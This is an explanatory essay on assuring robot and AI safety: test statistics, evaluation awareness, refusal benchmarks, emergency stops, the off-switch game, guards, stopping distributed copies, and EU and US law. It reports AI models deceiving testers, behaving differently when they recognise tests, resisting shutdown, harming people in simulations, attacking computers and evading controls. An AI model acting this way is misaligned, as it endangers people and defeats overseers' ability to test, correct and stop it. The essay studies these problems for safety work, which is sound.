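Waymo's driving software is probably the most thoroughly tested robot controller in public use. On September 24, 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. They had 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, and 82 percent fewer that caused any injury. Injury crashes were 93 percent rarer for pedestrians, 86 percent rarer for cyclists and 82 percent rarer for motorcyclists. The comparison is with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, as Waymo explained in June, and it includes every crash regardless of who caused it.

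The evidence is strong for serious injuries. Waymo calculated that its cars had 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the miles driven up to March, a reduction of 94 percent. That means about 3 crashes instead of about 50, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The evidence about deaths is weaker. The September announcement combines deaths with serious injuries. At Kalra and Paddock's benchmark rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles, and even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of what their test requires.

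Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed out two other limits: the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and catastrophic crashes are rare. The mileage is also uneven. By March, the cars had driven 80.6 million miles in Phoenix but only 5.4 million in Atlanta. Waymo produces these figures itself, although its research has passed peer review and it reports crashes to federal authorities.

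Waymo collected these miles in cities where it runs a taxi service, so most of them could not have informed the decision to start carrying passengers there. It had to make that decision on other evidence, including a formal safety review.

### When 99 percent is not enough

A robot that works with its hands produces data much faster than a car does. In an example from Rachman and colleagues, a robot makes 10,000 movements a day and 100 of them are mistakes. To make only one mistake a day, it would need a success rate of 99.99 percent. To make only one a year, it could fail only once in 3.65 million movements.

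Most mistakes would do no harm. If one in 10,000 injured someone, a robot that made 100 mistakes a day would injure a person about every 100 days. A carmaker might prevent these injuries by fencing the robot off from people, but a hospital could not fence it off from patients.

Developers could demonstrate a rate as low as one mistake a year fairly quickly. They would need about 11 million movements without a mistake (3 × 3.65 million), which 100 robots could complete in 11 days. Testing therefore suits a robot that repeats one job, even when a general model controls it.

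These calculations assume that test conditions resemble conditions in use and that the machine behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. Both assumptions hold for the packing arm, which handles the same boxes every day and cannot detect when it is being tested.

### Test conditions and real conditions

Waymo can limit its cars to roads like those where it has tested them, but the maker of a household robot has much less control over where the robot works. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit describes homes with children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. Cass thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems that developers use to learn from unexpected failures. iMerit sells data and so has an interest in this claim, but homes do differ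 from factories.

Suppose developers wanted to show that a household robot injures someone at most once in a million attempts at each of 200 tasks. They would need 3 million injury-free attempts at each task, or 600 million in total. If each attempt took ten minutes, 10,000 robots working day and night would need about 14 months. A large company might manage that, but the result would apply only to homes like the ones in the test. A human-level machine could also learn a new trade from a manual written after the tests ended.

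A model that behaves well in written tests can still fail when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then through a simulated robot that the models controlled. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had done so. The researchers designed these situations to provoke failures, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the models would fail in ordinary use. But written tests alone would not have revealed either problem.

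Even when they test the right situation, testers can also miss dangerous behavior if they measure only whether the robot completes its task. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), AI models controlled a simulated delivery robot. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, then continued the delivery. A tester who checked only whether the package arrived could have recorded those runs as successes. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone, so putting a general model in charge of a robot does not inevitably lead to this failure.

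A human-level machine should handle new conditions better than a packing arm would, because it is more intelligent. Similarly, a competent adult passes a driving test in under an hour and then copes with roads that weren't on the test. But examiners trust such a short test because they know from long experience what a pass predicts about human drivers. Nobody has that experience with a new kind of machine, and its abilities may combine in unfamiliar ways, as with the robot that could unscrew light bulbs but seldom screw them in. Tests therefore gradually resemble actual use less as machines become more general, though developers can partly restore the resemblance with more varied tests and records from actual use.

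### Models that recognise a test

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that millions of its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A task-specific machine can therefore behave differently when tested, but here people had deliberately programmed it to. General AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

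An early sign that AI models can notice tests came in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus, asked to find one sentence in a long text, remarked that someone might have put it there as a joke or a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises later findings. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its runs on some tests. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned suspecting a test rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Models that don't reason in writing before they answer mentioned this suspicion less than 1 percent of the time, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

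Researchers therefore also ask models directly whether an interaction is a test. Joe Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 records of conversations and other tasks. Li and colleagues built a newer version with 746 records of chats and coding agents' work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model read a record and answered up to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to arise naturally. Its score for the record was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another, so the researchers used a fifth of the records to choose the best set for each model.

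The measure of success was how often a model would give a higher score to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen real exchange. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1.

| Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Needham and colleagues, 2025 | 9 | Up to 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for agents' tasks |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | 12 | 0.76 to 0.89 |

The two rows use different records, so they don't show a trend. In the later study, the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Google's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.87, for example. The study does not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

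These scores may partly measure writing style. Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's work and found that all six considered Claude's real exchanges less test-like than those of other models. The identity of the model that wrote the exchange explained 11.25 percent of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none. The questions may also make a model suspicious when it otherwise wouldn't be, and a model could answer them dishonestly. Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on how well a model would recognise tests unprompted, provided it answers honestly.

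None of these records came from a robot. A model that controls a robot in simulation sees computer-generated images, and it might recognise these as part of a test more easily than it would an artificial conversation. A test with a real arm in a real kitchen would give it fewer clues.

### Why more testing does not solve this

Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what the machine does, and there is some evidence of this. Several teams have strengthened or suppressed the patterns inside a model that accompany recognition of a test, and Li and colleagues report that this changed safety-related behaviour. A model might behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it believes that nothing in the test is real. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked another organisation's computer, apparently because it thought the computer was part of an exercise.

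Suppose a robot does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks, but never when it recognises a test. The rate that testers see is:

*observed rate = true rate × share of tests that the robot fails to recognise*

If the robot recognises every test, a million test tasks will produce no dangerous acts. The car formula would then give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3 in a million, when it is actually 1,000 in a million. Ten million tasks would produce an even lower estimate that is just as wrong, because more testing reduces errors due to chance but not errors caused by the robot recognising the test.

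If the robot recognises 99 percent of tests, it will mistake 10,000 out of a million for real use and do something dangerous in about ten of those. The testers would still underestimate the danger a hundredfold, but they would know that it existed. Running many tests therefore helps as long as recognition is imperfect, but it helps less as models get better at recognising tests.

Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, is a strong candidate for a difference in kind. A failure rate estimated from tests is reliable only if the machine behaves the same way in use. If it acts differently when tested, enlarging the sample does not fix the estimate. Today's models already recognise many tests, so this problem does not require human-level intelligence. It does require some tendency to act on that recognition, which researchers have measured much less than the ability itself.

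Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars' exhaust on ordinary roads, and developers can try to test new models under similarly realistic conditions. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the last answer and having the new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style affected how realistic such conversations seemed, even after they replaced the last nine messages. The method also suits conversations better than robots, because a recording of a kitchen does not change when the robot drops a pan.

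Developers could instead let the machine work in real homes and watch it closely. That would show how it behaves when it believes, often correctly, that nobody is testing it. But people would bear the consequences of any failure. They might accept broken plates, but not a failure that nobody could reverse.

### Testing whether a robot refuses

Some newer tests check whether a robot recognises danger and responds sensibly before an accident happens. In September 2026, the company Robocurve asked three models to do five harmful tasks with a pair of real robot arms, such as pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup, putting a screwdriver in a toaster or stabbing a baby doll. It tested each model 20 times on each task. Tom's Hardware reports the results in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*.

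| Model | Trials | Refused for safety | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 2 | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 | 100 | 0 | 71 | 6 |

Claude refused only in the doll scene. This scene had the only instruction that named a violent act and the only humanlike target, so the test cannot show which of these led it to refuse. MolmoAct2 did the least harm because it was clumsy, and it would become more dangerous if its developers improved only its dexterity. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* notes that MolmoAct2 has no way to refuse in words. The test used a single wording for each instruction. The models may also have guessed that nobody would be hurt, in which case they might be more careful in a real kitchen.

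Training can greatly reduce this problem for dangers that developers have thought of. In *HazardArena* (2026), researchers trained a robot arm only on safe tasks and then gave it dangerous instructions that called for similar movements. It completed 46 percent of the safe tasks and 39.6 percent of the dangerous ones. After they added examples of refusal to its training, it completed 47.4 percent of the safe tasks but only 0.4 percent of the dangerous ones. That last figure is about 2 completions in 500 trials, so the true rate could be as high as 1.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. According to *HazardArena*, a low rate of completed harm also does not prove that the robot refused, because an arm can start a dangerous task and fail only because it drops something.

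Refusing to act is often the wrong response. A robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil over a child leaves the child in danger. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) therefore assesses how a robot chooses between recovering alone and handing control to a person. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic, introduced in July 2026, also tests the reasoning model that directs a robot's movements. Parada says it measures whether the model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

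DeepMind's launch announcements do not give scores for ASIMOV-Agentic, but they include two related results for the same model, Gemini Robotics ER 2. According to Google DeepMind, the model followed safety instructions correctly in 97.9 percent of cases, up from 47.2 percent for its predecessor, and correctly judged whether a person was within a metre in 93 percent, up from 51.1 percent. Hansen and Xu (2026) add in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it stopped a humanoid when someone came near and resumed work only when the area was clear.

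These improvements are large but still fall far short of what engineers require of a safety function. Even if only half of the errors about distance were failures to notice someone, the model would miss someone in 3 or 4 of every 100 cases. The packing arm's gate stop is allowed to fail dangerously at most once in a million hours. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the person-detection feature in its robot models as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

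A high score is also less reassuring when someone can keep trying. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google reported in November that Gemini 4 Argon had 99.5 percent resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's rules. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, a person making 200 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

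Refusal tests can show that a robot recognises particular dangers and that training has improved its response, but not that it will recognise dangers the tests left out. Like all behavioural tests, they are less reliable if the robot detects that it is being tested.

### Reading the model's internal states

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that engineers would have to verify what a general machine was trying to do. Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside AI models, is the most direct attempt at this. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Researchers can record these numbers for many tests and many real exchanges, and look for a weighted sum that is usually high for tests and low for real use. They can then compute this sum, called a linear probe, for new text without asking the model anything.

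*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) applied this approach to Llama-3.3-70B. Li and colleagues report that its probes could detect when the model recognized a test. Later work found that this recognition increased predictably with model size in four families of open models. Other researchers subtracted the pattern from a model as it ran to make it act as though it were in real use.

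Finding the internal pattern that shows a model has recognised a test lets developers do two things that longer tests do not. They can use a probe to identify the tests that the model has recognised, and avoid treating good behaviour in them as evidence about real use. They can also suppress the pattern and run the same test again to see whether the behaviour changes. If a robot handles knives carefully in both runs, its care probably doesn't depend on thinking that someone is checking.

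But a probe finds only the pattern that researchers trained it to find. They can collect thousands of labelled tests and real exchanges, but nobody has a comparable collection of models that secretly plan to harm people later. A low reading might mean that the model has no such plan, or that it represents the plan in some other way. Suppressing one pattern may also disturb others, so the model in the second run may differ slightly from the one customers will use. Outside assessors usually cannot examine the strongest models this way, because developers keep the internal numbers private. Reading internal states can therefore reveal some problems that do not show in behaviour, but it cannot yet confirm a machine's aims.

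### Written safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers already write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. For a household robot that carries hot drinks, the main claim might be that the risk of scalding someone in a particular care home is acceptably low. That claim would depend on smaller ones, such as that the robot notices people in its way, stops without spilling, and keeps its grip. A reviewer could then see that the claim about noticing people relies on a test that the model fails 7 percent of the time.

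Li and colleagues recommend reporting how easily a model recognises each test alongside its results, because a safety case that relies on those results must account for the possibility that the model behaves differently in use. But if no test or probe can show how a machine behaves when it detects no sign of being observed, the safety case can only state the assumption that it will behave as it did in testing, and reviewers must decide whether to accept that.

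AI models also increasingly help produce the evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes part of a safety case for RobotCorp, a company that uses an AI agent to write code for its robot. One branch of the argument claims that the agent's part in producing test files, comments and other records has not made them less trustworthy as evidence. Another claim is that the agent cannot alter the safety case or the review and approval process, and that this exclusion is "enforced and monitored rather than asserted". The packing arm's engineers did not need such a claim, because the arm could not edit its own test report.

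## Emergency stops and independent safeguards

If testing misses a danger, someone must be able to stop the machine. For the packing arm, that means pressing a red button. ABB, which makes industrial arms, defines an emergency stop as a state that overrides all other robot controls, removes power from the motors and lasts until someone resets it by hand. The button acts on the power supply, so it works even when the arm's program is wrong.

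### Stopping by cutting the power

IEC 60204-1, an electrical standard for machinery, defines three categories of stop. In a category 0 stop, a robot arm loses power immediately and each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm follows its path while it slows down, and loses power once it has stopped. In a category 2 stop, it stops but keeps power. Universal Robots uses category 0 for faults and exceeded safety limits, category 1 for the emergency stop, and category 2 for protective stops, such as when someone opens a gate.

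Cutting the power makes the packing arm safe because the arm needs no power to stay still. Springs close the brakes on such arms and electricity holds them open, so the brakes clamp when the power goes off. The base is bolted to the floor, and the gripper stays closed. ABB leaves power only on the circuits that release the brakes by hand, which lets rescuers move the arm off someone it has pinned.

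### Robots that fall over

A humanoid that balances on two legs needs power to stay upright, so the same three stops affect it differently.

| Stop | Power | Packing arm | Balancing humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Off at once | Brakes clamp and the arm stays put | Falls over |
| Category 1 | Off after the machine has stopped | Slows down along its path, then the brakes clamp | Can sit or kneel first, if its controller works |
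| Category 2 | Stays on | Holds its position | Stands, but still depends on its controller |

A humanoid that falls during an emergency stop could land on the person the stop was meant to protect. If it weighs 70 kg and its centre of mass drops 0.8 m, the fall releases 70 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 550 joules, more than a large arm with 200 kg of moving mass carries at 2 m/s.

A category 0 stop relies on the machine being harmless without power. A balancing robot can fall when it loses power, so it poses a different kind of safety problem from the packing arm. This difference has nothing to do with intelligence, since a humanoid that could only stack boxes would fall just as hard.

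Sitting down before the power goes off is safer, but it relies on the robot's controller, and people often press an emergency stop because the controller has gone wrong. Engineers could add a second, much simpler controller that can only lower the robot to the floor. They could also keep people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them.

ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance and "could become unstable in the absence of power". Existing standards leave a gap, according to *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, a notice of the proposal from the British standards body BSI. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial workplaces. In June 2026, the new standard was still a committee draft, an early stage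 at which ISO's members comment on the text. It applies only to workplaces that keep the public out, and a second part will deal with complete installations.

An accident in August 2026 showed how hard it can be to stop a humanoid in public. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) reported that, during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, a robot lost its remote-control connection, fell on its back and thrashed its arms and legs while engineers struggled to power it down. A columnist for Mint wrote that the engineers had to pin it to the floor to switch it off. According to Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026), the available reports point to a technical fault, not a robot acting independently.

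This robot had already fallen, so cutting its power would have been safe, but the engineers had trouble reaching the switch while the machine was kicking. The packing arm's enabling switch avoids this problem because letting go of it stops the arm. A humanoid could similarly sit down and switch off whenever it loses contact with its operator. The Mint columnist wants household robots to have a hardware stop that works without Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's compliance.

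### The off-switch game

Unlike the packing arm, a machine that plans ahead may try to stay on as a means to its other goals. Some language models have interfered with shutdown in experiments, including one experiment with a physical robot. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), clear instructions reduced this interference, though not reliably in every model tested.

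*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. If the papers are rubbish, this is worth +10 to the owner. If the owner needs one of them, it is worth −20. The robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that they are rubbish. Its options have these expected values:

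- Throwing them out without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Asking an owner who never makes a mistake: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Asking is best because the owner stops the robot only when the papers matter. Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer 20 percent of the time. Asking is then worth:

*0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2*

The robot still does better by asking. But if it is 95 percent sure that the papers are rubbish, the harm from the same owner's mistakes outweighs the benefit of the owner's knowledge.

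| Robot's belief that the papers are rubbish | Owner's error rate | Act without asking | Switch off | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 0 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |

If the owner errs 20 percent of the time, the robot benefits from asking only when its confidence is between 33 and 89 percent. It would switch itself off below that range and act without asking above it.

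Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and gains if it thinks its action could be either good or bad. They conclude that developers should make machines appropriately uncertain about what people want. A robot that is too uncertain is of little use, because it asks about every sheet of paper. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the need for a robot to be uncertain enough to defer but certain enough to be useful.

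Sometimes a machine should ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult in the car. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler would probably press the button for no good reason. Similarly, if the robot with the papers is right to be 95 percent sure, its owner is better off on average when it doesn't ask. The danger comes from a robot that is 95 percent sure when it shouldn't be, because it has the least reason to respect the off switch when people most need it to.

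A human-level machine would often be more confident about an unfamiliar job than the packing arm's designers could have been, and it would notice its supervisors' mistakes. It would therefore have less reason to defer to them, even if it only wanted to help.

### Would an order to stop change the machine's mind?

An order to stop is itself evidence that something is wrong. In the example, a robot that starts out 95 percent sure should become less confident when its owner says no. The chance that the papers matter rises from 5 percent to:

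*(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 17 percent*

Throwing the papers out would still have an expected value of about 4.8, so the robot would have a reason to disobey a direct order to stop. But if losing an important paper were worth −100 instead of −20, the same order would bring the expected value down to about −9, and the robot would stop.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026) similarly argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that if people urgently tell a machine to stop because it may cause a catastrophe, a machine that cares at all about their welfare should take the warning seriously. Thorstad compares such a machine to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A machine may fail to do everything people want and still care enough not to destroy them. Thorstad therefore thinks that arguments for catastrophic shutdown resistance must also assume that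 the machine would be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. Thorstad also points out that Schlatter and colleagues' task involved no significant harm, which makes it weak evidence about what a model would do in an emergency.

Thorstad's reply works for a machine that understands what the order to stop is evidence of. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming error could prevent that understanding. Suppose a programmer gets a sign wrong, so that the robot values the loss of an important paper at +20 instead of −20. The robot would then expect 14 from acting and only 6 from asking an owner who never errs, although acting is really worth −2. No order to stop would change its choice, because it believes both possible outcomes are good.

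In Carey's own game, a machine has a 10 percent chance of such an error, and the human loses on average whatever orders they give. Hard-wiring the machine to obey a shutdown order turns this into an average gain of 0.9. The loss returns if the machine can take a route that avoids the point where the order would work. A machine might also reuse the switch's parts or start another program that has no off switch. Carey concludes that people should not have to get all of a machine's beliefs and values right before they can turn it off. Relying on one small, verified shutdown module would be safer, though this too fails if the machine can get around it.

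### Other reasons not to defer

A machine might not seek the information its supervisor could give it. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that the game assumes a machine that maximises expected value and is certain to draw the right conclusion from each answer. A machine designed to give extra weight to worst cases may prefer not to ask, because an answer could mislead it. In many realistic cases, it is also too hard for any computer to work out exactly how to update its beliefs, so a sensible machine would allow for its own errors.

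Neth also questions whether a machine would hear the answer correctly. In one example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If Rob misheard 2 percent of Alice's answers, asking would be worth only about 39.7, and Rob would do better to book without asking her.

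Even a person who never errs may not know enough to be worth asking. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the code was made for. All four combinations are equally likely:

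| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should say yes only on the new system, which gives an average value of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about the other kind. The best possible assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information can even make the assistant defer less.

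If the assistant could tell the human everything it knew, the human could safely make every decision. Sharing everything is realistic for a robot with a few papers, but much less so for a human-level machine that has read a firm's entire records, especially if it thinks ten times as fast as its supervisor.

Some researchers have tried to make machines indifferent to how long they run. Thorstad describes a project by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that trained agents to collect coins in a simple grid world with this indifference. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent can stop after two steps or extend the game to five and collect more coins. An indifferent agent picks at random, however many coins the longer game offers. This removes a reason to resist shutdown, but a factory owner would not want a machine that had no preference between finishing an order and stopping halfway through.

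None of these objections applies to a cut-off that the machine cannot reach, such as the packing arm's button, which works however the program models its owner. The game matters most where a machine could disable its safeguards, and there good objectives would be a backup at best.

### Guards around an untrusted model

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) proposes relying on an AI model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems, called guards, that can overrule it. Engineers who build aircraft controls combine testing with a nearly complete understanding of how the controls work, because testing alone would take about 115,000 years of operation to establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Nobody understands a large AI model that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby want the evidence of safety to come from the guards.

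If a drone must stay inside a certain area, an AI model can fly it freely there while an ordinary navigation system checks its position and takes over at the boundary. The navigation system contains no AI, so engineers can verify it by established methods. The fence around the packing arm works in much the same way.

A self-driving car is harder to safeguard because the safeguard has to detect pedestrians. If it relies on the driving software's own model of the road, it will miss every pedestrian that the software misses. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path.

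A simple radar that triggers the brakes needs no AI, but it can't prevent every type of crash and may brake for a cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest several layers of protection, as in a nuclear plant. A second AI system with its own view of the road would prevent most dangerous situations, so the emergency brake would rarely have to act. They would not claim that the second AI system is highly reliable by itself, since a scene that confuses one system may confuse both.

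This approach works best for AI with a specific function, because engineers can list its hazards and decide what the guard should check. If an AI model designs a bridge, for example, conventional software can calculate whether the bridge would stand, regardless of how the model arrived at the design. An AI medical adviser doesn't need to answer questions about chemical weapons, so its developers can block them all.

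For general-purpose AI, nobody knows in advance what the guard should forbid. A model that rewrites an essay may be helping a non-native speaker or helping a student cheat, and the text alone may not show which. Developers can build protections into the model itself, but the model's misunderstandings affect these too. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer external checks, by people, rules or a different model, that each customer adapts to a particular use, though they expect even these to provide only weak assurance.

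They consider AGI "infeasible to guard". They think that nobody can identify the hazards of a technology that does not exist yet, and that a guard might not share the concepts the machine uses to understand the world. They favor aligning AGI's goals with people's and making society more resilient instead.

That verdict does not hold for every job. If a human-level machine kept a firm's accounts, the bank could cap the total paid out each day, and the cap would hold however clever the machine was, unless the machine persuaded someone to raise it. Safeguards work for a human-level machine wherever a simple measurement can identify the harm, but they fail for outputs such as computer code or business advice, where recognising the harm may take as much intelligence as producing it.

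In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby also doubted that AGI would be a great threat by itself until machines could form teams with shared goals, because people could work together to outwit it. A year later, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The attack did not require the full human ability to build alliances, but it makes their argument much weaker.

### When recovery is not enough

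Safeguards sometimes fail, and people then have to repair the damage. After a train crash, for instance, a railway can clear the line, compensate the victims and improve its signals. Bloomfield and Rushby call this resilience and consider it a good strategy for new technology when the failures are tolerable, because people can learn from them.

They do not think it can be the main strategy for irreversible harm, which leaves no chance to recover and try again. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that existential risks might require a failure rate of roughly one in a trillion, a thousand times stricter than for aircraft. Nobody can demonstrate anything close to that for today's AI models.

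Some resilience methods would still help. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using them to detect near misses, so that people can impose controls before a system is able to do irreversible harm. One such near miss occurred in the months before the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI's agents used unauthorised message boards during training.

### Switching off software that runs elsewhere

A hardware cut-off stops whatever depends on that hardware. Cutting the power to the packing arm makes its program harmless, because the program can do harm only through the arm. The humanoids that run Gemini Robotics 2.5 depend on a model in the cloud. Cutting the power to one robot's motors protects the people beside it, but the model can continue to control other robots.

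A human-level machine could also send messages, make payments and write software without any body. To stop it, its owners would have to shut down the servers it runs on, and they would need to know where all of them were. Suppose they run 1,000 copies and each shutdown order has an independent 99.9 percent chance of working. The chance that every copy stops is:

*0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37 percent*

At least one copy would probably keep running, and if it had the files and enough access, it could restart the others. Copies outside the owners' control would be even harder to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers can use a powerful model to train a much smaller one that performs nearly as well and runs on a single modest computer. The developers don't need the original's files to do this, so locking those files away would not fully prevent copying.

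An emergency stop for software therefore has to remove its access as well as its power. The owners could cancel its passwords, block its payments and disconnect it from the network, which would limit the harm even if some copies survived. They could also make each permission expire after an hour unless a person renewed it. Like the packing arm's enabling switch, this safeguard would take effect if the supervisors did nothing, so it would help even when nobody had noticed a problem, as with the false police tip that Anthropic discovered after 72 days.

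The assumption that a machine is in one place fails for any software that runs in many copies, including a simple computer worm, so this difference in kind does not depend on intelligence either. But intelligence makes it harder to find and stop every copy, since a capable machine could hide some or persuade people to keep them running.

Stopping every copy could also do harm. If a hospital relied on the machine to order drugs and schedule operations, a sudden shutdown could endanger patients. Staff or simpler software would need to take over first, just as a humanoid robot should sit down before it loses power.

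## Which laws and standards apply to each machine

EU machinery law requires an emergency stop on the packing arm. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law on the most advanced ("frontier") AI models has an equally specific rule for stopping every copy of a human-level machine. Several laws affecting the three machines did not yet apply in early December 2026.

| Starts to apply | Law | Machines mainly affected |
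|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | EU duties on developers of general-purpose AI models | General-purpose robot, human-level machine |
| January 2026 | California's frontier AI law | Human-level machine |
| December 9, 2026 | New EU rules on liability for defective products | All three |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Human-level machine |
| January 20, 2027 | EU Machinery Regulation | All three, as physical machines |
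| December 2, 2027 | EU duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | Human-level machine |
| August 2, 2028 | AI requirements within EU machinery law | General-purpose robot |

### The packing arm

The company that combines the arm with its gripper, conveyor and fence is legally the manufacturer of the finished cell. Before selling the cell in the EU, it must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the cell meets the health and safety requirements of machinery law. It assesses the risks, keeps a file of its calculations and test results, signs a declaration that the cell complies, and attaches the CE mark. The manufacturer of a packing cell can do all of this itself, but an independent organisation has to check the work for a short list of riskier products.

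Technical standards such as ISO 12100 are voluntary, but they make this process easier. Once the EU has formally accepted a standard, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer that uses another method has to show that the method meets those requirements.

These rules still come from a 2006 directive, which each member state wrote into its own law. The Machinery Regulation replaces it on January 20, 2027, and explicitly covers software, autonomous systems, cybersecurity and AI, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The new regulation changes little for the packing arm, whose program contains no AI.

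If the arm injures someone, compensation can come from two main sources, the employer and the manufacturer. Employers must provide safe equipment and training, so a factory that removed the fence would be responsible for the injury. The manufacturer is liable if the product was defective, for example because the gate switch did not stop the arm. In the United States, workers' compensation pays injured employees regardless of fault, but usually prevents them from suing their employer. The family of Robert Williams, who died at the Ford plant in 1979, therefore sued the robot's manufacturer, and a jury awarded them $10 million in 1983.

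The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, and courts may consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. The victim does not have to prove the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but excludes purely financial losses. It would therefore help someone burned by a robot, but not a firm whose human-level machine paid the wrong supplier.

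### The general-purpose robot

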